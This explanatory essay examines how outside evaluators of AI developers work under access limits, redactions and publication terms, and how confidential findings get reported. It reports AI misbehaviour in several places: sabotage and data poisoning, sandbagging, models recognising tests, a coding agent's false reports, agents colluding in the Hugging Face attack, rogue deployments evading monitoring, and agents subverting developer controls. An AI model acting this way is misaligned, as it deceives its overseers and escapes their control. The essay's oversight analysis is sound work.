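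Some evaluators don't have the right to publish, which is a separate issue from redaction. Anthropic's lowest tier of access requires evaluators to get approval before they publish anything, so Anthropic can block a whole report. SecureBio works under these terms and has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, so approval is possible.

An approval clause can make the public record misleading even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews, 10 favourable and 10 that find serious problems. If the companies approve all the favourable reviews but only 4 of the others, readers see 14 reviews, 71% of them favourable, although only 50% of the completed reviews were.

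Transluce has editorial control over its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction keeps unreleased products secret, but it could also hide the most important result. Suppose a researcher found false reports in 20% of attempts by an internal agent, which might be writing code for the company's next model, and in 2% of attempts by the released agent. These terms would let her publish only the 2% figure.

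In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about leaking trade secrets. An unnamed person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, and later that week the company announced terms with METR that gave it less control than it had reportedly sought. If the report is accurate, evaluators can negotiate better publication terms, though well-known evaluators that a company badly wants to recruit probably have an advantage.

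Companies may also delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before anyone reports them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for an agent's high rate of false reports, because customers who knew about it could protect themselves by checking the agent's work. A delay also lets the company announce a repair along with the bad news. Unless the evaluator's access lasts long enough to test the repair, readers have to trust the company's account of it.

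### Describing the limits, and appealing against them

Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and treats this right as essential to the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

A simple calculation shows why readers need this information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain serious fault. An evaluator with full access would find the fault, if it exists, 80% of the time, and one with limited access would find it 30% of the time. Neither ever reports a fault that isn't there. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists anyway is

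full access: (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

limited access: (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23%

The published sentence, "we found no evidence of the fault", could be the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know what the evaluator could see may be far too reassured. Nobody knows these probabilities in practice, but a list of refused requests gives readers some idea of how much to discount a clean result.

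Even with this right, people who read only the headline won't learn about the limits. Evaluators can help by stating the limits next to the conclusion instead of in an appendix.

An escalation clause sets out who decides when the two sides disagree. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This process is better than leaving every decision to the person who refused the request, because senior people can overrule a cautious lawyer. But the committee is still part of the foundation's board, and appeals take time. A two-week argument over one dataset would use up a third of a six-week pilot.

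### The 2026 agreements compared

The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic's tiers and on the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors for the rest.

| Agreement | People and time | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
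| Anthropic, second tier | Depends on the project | Broader questions, with more information than the first tier | Publication without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six staff, with company hardware and office space | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | Publication rights similar to the second tier; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
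| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Whether models subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice | Approved contacts; two public reports, subject to redactions; attestation for what employees say |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No pay; redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
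| OpenAI and METR | Resources as the two agree | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a preliminary agreement to test monitoring as well | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs through model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

At Anthropic, METR has roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, while Apollo works at OpenAI under what it calls "scoped rules of access". Both teams have six people, so team size doesn't explain the difference.

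### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without prior approval and can often learn about a problem by reading an old discussion of it.

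Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, pointed out the footnote. In September, before Apollo Research made its agreement, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

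OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a process for giving assessors formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the American government and AI companies.

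The access is valuable, and for some questions it may matter more than Slack messages. Checkpoints and training data would help our researcher trace the false reports, whereas messages might reveal that engineers had noticed the reports earlier and decided to release the agent anyway. Messages matter less for assessing a model than for assessing the company.

The pilots are also much longer than OpenAI's previous investigation by outsiders. Three researchers spent six days on site examining the Hugging Face incident, or 18 working days between them. If Apollo's six people all worked full-time for four months, they would have about 500 working days.

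None of this makes the access employee-like. Under the current terms, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, although it could still do so by widening the agreements in 2027. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord and left out Altman's pledge, and worries that the company is retreating from that pledge.

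In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. The article may be describing the limits Apollo disclosed in November rather than a later cut. Nightingale's researchers also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. If they are right, after four months of work Apollo might only be able to explain why it couldn't tell whether the models subvert their developers' controls.

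### AEF-1 and the Transluce pilot

The lack of agreed standards is a difficulty, but evaluators had already begun to develop them. Apollo published its principles in September, and METR published its proposal in October. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate.

Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. Readers could then see the terms behind a finding and compare them with those of another evaluator that used the same standard. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, so the report can't appear before mid-January 2027, but Transluce has already disclosed enough to check each of the pilot's conditions.

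| Condition | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed | What to look for in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought | How many models and runs the conclusions rest on |
| Internal evidence | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety-case documents | Who selected the tests, and how |
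| Methods | Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests | Whether it could run the tests it thought most important |
| Further access | Transluce can ask and OpenAI decides | The list of refusals |
| Staff | OpenAI screens people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Whether it rejected anyone |
| Money | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Whether the computing was sufficient |
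| Editing | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions | Which conclusions lost their evidence |
| Internal-only models | No public results | Whether the restriction affected the conclusions |
| Disputes | Appeals to executives and the Safety and Security Committee | How long appeals took and who won them |

A safety case, mentioned in the second row, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

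The line on further access is one of the better ones because, although OpenAI can refuse a request, it knows that Transluce will tell the public, which discourages unreasonable refusals. The line on staff is weaker because Transluce has promised to publish the answers to its requests for access, but not the results of the screening. Transluce also has its own Independence and Transparency Policy, which readers can hold it to.

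The restriction on internal-only models is the hardest to make up for through disclosure. Transluce's main task is to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Suppose one test detects deception in every released model but fails to detect it in an internal one. Transluce could publish only the results for the released models, which would make the test look better than it is. Transluce could say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee would receive the unredacted findings. But other developers that use a similar test would not learn what it had missed.

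## Reporting findings under confidentiality

When Transluce publishes its findings on OpenAI's tests, readers will have to judge its conclusions after seeing only part of the evidence. METR has been publishing such reports for longer. Between August 2025 and November 2026, it saw more and more of the companies' private information, but readers couldn't always check more of what it reported.

It helps to distinguish a report's conclusion, the evidence it publishes, the evidence it withholds and what readers must therefore take on trust. Suppose our researcher concludes that a change in training halved the coding agent's false reports. She publishes the rates on her own tasks, and the company removes the rates on customers' tasks and the details of the training change. Anyone with access to the agent can check that it improved on her tasks, but readers have to trust her that it also improved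 on customers' tasks and that the training change was the reason.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists generally have to trust that an evaluator such as METR, where she works, isn't lying, but that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions rather than trust the evaluator's judgement. She calls this aim "evidence transparency" and gives three reasons for it. Companies find it hard to share details with competitors privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what is public. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from faster AI, could join the argument about safety standards. The public could tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one, which is nearly impossible if both publish only a verdict.

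### GPT-5 and a pilot risk report

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, combined tests of the model with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR asked OpenAI to confirm. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer.

OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had redacted: details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, similarly describes METR's earlier pre-release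 work with companies as informal pilots.

Once GPT-5 was on sale, anyone could test what it could do. But no outsider could check OpenAI's answers to the checklist, and after the redactions readers didn't know exactly what METR had asked. Sato's statement that the cuts made no difference is probably true, but readers have to take it on trust.

Two months later, METR reviewed a company's argument instead of a model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic had listed nine ways this might happen, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and gave three reasons to doubt all of them: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous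 goals.

METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It interviewed employees and asked follow-up questions, including whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or its underlying documents. It then published its checklist of questions without Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it had removed from its own report. METR considered:

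- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether the public reasons for removing it were justified
- whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest in seeing it
- whether any of it mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical details such as how the company filters training data. METR considered only two material, an estimate of the increase in effective compute for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version mentioned that Anthropic had shared this information.

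METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. Its final review raised 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier version. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the earlier issues. The public can see little of the private exchange that improved the report.

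Readers could still follow much of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would find it difficult to underperform on purpose because the company had worked hard to train it to be reliable. METR replied that this training might have concentrated on short tasks, which would leave the model freer to underperform on long ones. Readers can see that this objection is sensible without confidential information, but they would need a description of the training to check whether it is correct.

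### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the argument

In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of a risk report, one of the version it had received and one of a revised version, so readers could see what changed between them. It did this first for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and applied the same four tests to the redactions (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and worried that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested. METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

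In May 2026, METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR thought the survey showed little about risk because of its size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people, one such mistake would change the result by five percentage points.

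METR also noticed that the argument didn't address the possibility that AI would accelerate research substantially before it could automate all of it, which could also be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Using that evidence is reasonable when judging a model that has been on sale for three months, but it wasn't available to anyone deciding in February whether to release the model. A headline that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit the more useful finding that Anthropic's report did not give enough evidence for its conclusion.

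A report with no redactions can withhold more evidence than a heavily redacted one, because a company doesn't need to redact what it left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the section under review relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey itself, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

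### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies regularly, instead of one model at a time. The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the agents' ability to make such deployments robust to grow substantially within months.

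METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. Each company received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval.

METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it admitted that this had affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. One result was the "silent exit", which let a company withdraw for any reason, without METR revealing that it had taken part, until the company had approved any of its private information for the public report.

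Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started and withdrew. Any missing results are likely to be the worse ones, as with an approval clause. METR may have had little choice but to let companies withdraw, since some might not have joined otherwise, and a report on one or two would have been less useful. But it could still have published the number that withdrew, without naming them.

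METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and its report mentioned redactions only if METR considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without any note. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. Someone reading quickly could easily take this to mean that the companies removed very little.

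METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful author cuts weak and irrelevant claims, but one who needs a company's goodwill may cut weak criticism more readily than weak praise. The report could then be too favorable to the company even if each cut was defensible. Readers can't tell whether this happened because they don't have the drafts.

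METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four watches its agents least carefully won't find out from the report, so that company is under less pressure to improve.

All these influences favour the companies, which affects how much weight each finding deserves. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with four developers has little reason to exaggerate when it writes that their agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment. Its more comforting finding, that the agents could not make such a deployment very robust, deserves closer inspection. METR stands by both findings, and there is no sign in the report that it changed a conclusion to please anyone.

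### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on the Hugging Face break-in, which Business Standard describes as a multi-day attack. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them eventually joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

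This report probably comes closest in the series to Cotra's ideal. She thinks anyone who reads it carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its code or prompts. The prompts would be useful because METR presumably used language models to sort through so many messages, and the results might have been different with another prompt. Outsiders can assess the evidence METR chose to present, but they can't repeat the selection.

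OpenAI had relatively little to lose from openness here, because the attack was already public and a conversation between misbehaving agents reveals little about how to train a better model. METR staff have also tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found new weaknesses in both, according to METR's *Updates*.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's next large assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and covered a subject of great interest to Anthropic's competitors. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

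METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 working days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic gave METR free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computing power, internal surveys, and records of which employees contributed to which advances. It also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* notes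 that the company also shared more than the two sides had first planned.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio depends on the method and the choice of models. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it added newer, unreleased models.

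METR then combined this with everything else it had seen. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

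Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. If AI makes a fraction f of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

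1 / (1 − f + f/12)

This equals 2 when f is about 55%. Even if the employees are right about their own tasks, the company as a whole might move only twice as fast because it still has to wait for the remaining 45% of the work. The two numbers can therefore both be true, though the calculation doesn't show that this is happening at Anthropic.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. It had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and was not confident in its final view.

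### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

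METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table or the rest of the text describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Our researcher could do the same in her report on the coding agent. She would list the false-report rate on her own tasks as evidence she could discuss. Next to it, she would write that she had also relied on the rate on customers' tasks but could not give the number. Readers would then know which of her conclusions depended on evidence missing from the report.

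Describing a redaction can give away the secret. If a researcher wrote that the company had removed "the effect of rewarding the agent for admitting failure", competitors would know what to try. METR says that some of the redactions Anthropic requested are hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hide. It also had to replace its detailed description of the data it had seen with a summary.

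Three of METR's conclusions show how much the required trust can vary within one report.

| Conclusion | Evidence shown | Evidence withheld | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Growth in benchmark scores, with an error range and alternative estimates | More detailed estimates of the acceleration | Anthropic's scores for models that nobody outside can test, and METR's weighing of the rest |
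| AI causes most of the acceleration | Summaries of interviews and polls | Exactly what is driving the speed-up | METR's judgement of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI |
| No serious bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | The conclusion and METR's doubts about it | The analysis of particular bottlenecks | Nearly everything |

The estimate of current speed requires the least trust in METR. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement, not a confidence interval, but it is only slightly wider than the benchmark result and has much the same centre. The withheld evidence apparently didn't move METR's estimate far from what the published scores suggest, or make METR much more certain. Someone who distrusts METR's judgement entirely could still conclude from the scores that progress has probably accelerated.

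Readers have almost nothing else to go on when judging whether bottlenecks are absent. This is unfortunate, because whether AI progress will accelerate further matters more for safety than how fast it was in October. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, given the stakes, and that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence. METR's and Anthropic's researchers are both very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence into one picture, and outside scientists might have helped them do so.

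Redaction alone can't explain METR's conclusion, since Anthropic had no power to make METR reach a different one. But the evaluator's dependence on the company is a less useful guide here than it was for the report on four developers, because it isn't obvious which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. Rapid progress may alarm regulators but please investors, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

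Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. Withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive for a particular passage.

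This conflict will arise in almost any study of what speeds up AI development. To show that a certain change caused an improvement, an evaluator has to describe the change, and a good description may help a competitor copy it. Anthropic had the same problem when it argued that AI had contributed little to the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling interviews with the people responsible its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

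A small difference between the private and public versions of a report can change what readers learn, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

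The public sentence was true if the estimate was right, but readers could easily have assumed a figure of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could not have inferred this from the public wording, so the review was valuable to them even without the full private text.

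### Two sets of redaction rules

In November, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which seems to contradict the terms it had announced three weeks earlier for METR's embedded team. Those October terms allow Anthropic to redact only narrow categories of information.

The two sets of rules almost certainly belong to different agreements. McCandlish says the study of research speed began well before the embedded evaluation and is separate from it. The dates support him, because METR started the study on 12 August, a month before Anthropic's chief executive publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators. The teams are also separate, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

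So the November redactions didn't break the October promise, but they aren't evidence of how well it works either. The November report shouldn't be read as the first written under the new, more generous terms.

Those terms might not have allowed METR to publish the missing evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives only examples of the protected areas, and in October Anthropic cited computing and training information as commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. Much of what METR saw for the November report was information of that kind. If the narrow protected areas turn out to include it, the embedded team could have to omit the same evidence, though it could complain publicly. Readers can check whether the team's first report gives figures on computing power and training or only METR's opinion of them.

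## Getting the work judged by other researchers

When details are confidential, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Other researchers can reduce that reliance by checking the work, but only if they know about it, have a reason to examine it and can get what they need to do so. All three conditions depend partly on where the author publishes.

### Five ways to publish

In peer review, a conference or journal asks a few researchers in the same field to judge whether a paper's claims follow from its evidence. Evaluation and interpretability researchers also get their work judged in four other ways. The times in the table are typical but can vary.

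| Route | Who checks it first | What they check | Time | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal | A few researchers in the field | Methods, argument and use of earlier work | Months, often longer for a journal | Credit towards a doctorate, job or tenure |
| Preprint, a paper put online before any review | The server's moderators | Whether it is a real paper on a suitable subject | Days | A public date, and citations |
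| Developer's own site | Colleagues and the company's reviewers | The science, and whether it gives away secrets | When the company is ready | Attention, and standing in the company |
| System card | The developer's staff | Tests of the new model | By the release date | Influence on a release, but little personal credit |
| Forum post | Usually nobody | Nothing until readers comment | Minutes | Quick criticism and a reputation on the forum |

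Peer reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, and they usually can't if the model is closed. They can tell our researcher that she forgot to compare easy tasks with hard ones, but they have to trust her count of the coding agent's false reports. She would probably post a preprint before submitting the paper to a conference, since the company may have replaced the agent by the time the reviewers decide.

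AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. To compare AI safety research with AI ethics research, they took the 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. The newest safety research often appears only as preprints and blog posts, so they had to add work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of safety research.

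A language model then scored how far each paper dealt with the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement". That word is too strong for many of them, because a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field. But safety researchers evidently can't count on much criticism from researchers in the other field.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports served some of the purposes of peer review, though Anthropic had a say in choosing the reviewer.

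### Two interpretability communities

For several years, two groups studied the insides of language models with little contact with each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history in *Mechanistic?* from the side of the older group, academics in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language). They were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and a major conference in their field gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

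The other group began with image recognition. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's decision. Many researchers had begun to distrust those methods. When Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, others in that field already had similar aims.

Many who followed them came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case a better understanding of models helped people build more dangerous ones.

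When mechanistic interpretability researchers started submitting to conferences, the academics complained that they were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. A popular guide to the field credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes, although two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. The mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

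The academics' complaints included missing citations and missing baselines (a baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat). The missing baselines are more serious because they can make a new method look better than it is, while a missing citation mostly harms the person who deserved the credit.

The split has narrowed since then. Mechanistic researchers now publish at general machine-learning conferences, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics adopting the "mechanistic" label, partly because students and funders like it. But a year later, *Unboxing the Black Box* found that academics had not widely adopted the term. In 2024, mechanistic researchers still tended to avoid the specialist language venues, where reviewers are most likely to know the older work.

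### What counts as an explanation

Academics had already argued about how to validate an explanation. Their early probes seemed to find grammar and meaning throughout a network's internal values. But many of these methods appeared to extract more information from random values than from a trained model's, because the researchers had designed the experiments badly. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, regardless of what the network's values encode.

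Our researcher needs to rule this out. Suppose her probe uses the coding agent's activations to identify 85% of the failed programs. She could train the same kind of probe on an untrained network of the same design, and if that probe identifies 80%, only the remaining five points are evidence of what the agent has learned.

Even a good probe finds only a correlation, so the strictest common definition of "mechanistic" requires causal evidence. The researcher must change something inside the model and show that the output changes as predicted, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California. Some researchers also want the complete path from input to output. *Induction heads*, perhaps the best-known mechanistic discovery, would not meet that standard. These parts of a model help it continue a pattern such as "ABABA" by finding an earlier "A" and looking at what came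 next. They don't explain how the model recognises that the text is a repeating pattern, or how it finally produces the "B".

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the complete-path standard excludes most early mechanistic work and that few researchers had adopted it. It also seems too strict for many purposes. A company that wants an alarm for false reports needs a probe that works on new tasks, and may not care why it works. Anyone who claims that the agent knows it has failed should have to test that claim by intervening on the model. The complete path matters most for a claim that the agent has no hidden way of deceiving its users, since a partial explanation could leave out the mechanism that does so.

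Other researchers do test Anthropic's papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, though mostly after publication. Its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders have received more scrutiny than most peer-reviewed papers get. They prompted many follow-up studies, and EleutherAI trained autoencoders for every layer of the open-weight Llama 3 8B. Google DeepMind later found that sparse autoencoders compared unfavourably with linear probes.

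All this tested the method, but Anthropic's claims about its own models are much harder to check, because nobody outside the company can repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku without its weights. An outsider could look for a Texas step in an open-weight model. Finding one would make Anthropic's account more believable, but its absence would be only weak evidence against that account, since the other model may have memorised the answer. The best replication would be by a vetted outsider studying the original model on Anthropic's computers.

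### The standing of benchmark papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. A new test often contains no new algorithm, so reviewers looking for one might reject it as unoriginal. Reviewers in a separate track can concentrate on whether the test measures what its authors claim.

Researchers often complain that work on benchmarks earns too little credit. People who maintain a test have a stronger case than those who create one, because correcting the answers to hundreds of old problems is slow and hard to present as a discovery. The complaint isn't very convincing when the test is new and popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks heavily influence which research people pursue and fund, and Vals AI attracted investors by building them.

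### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians created them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, reporting a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch released a new version of its preprint that day, thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch had not mentioned the company in the four earlier versions.

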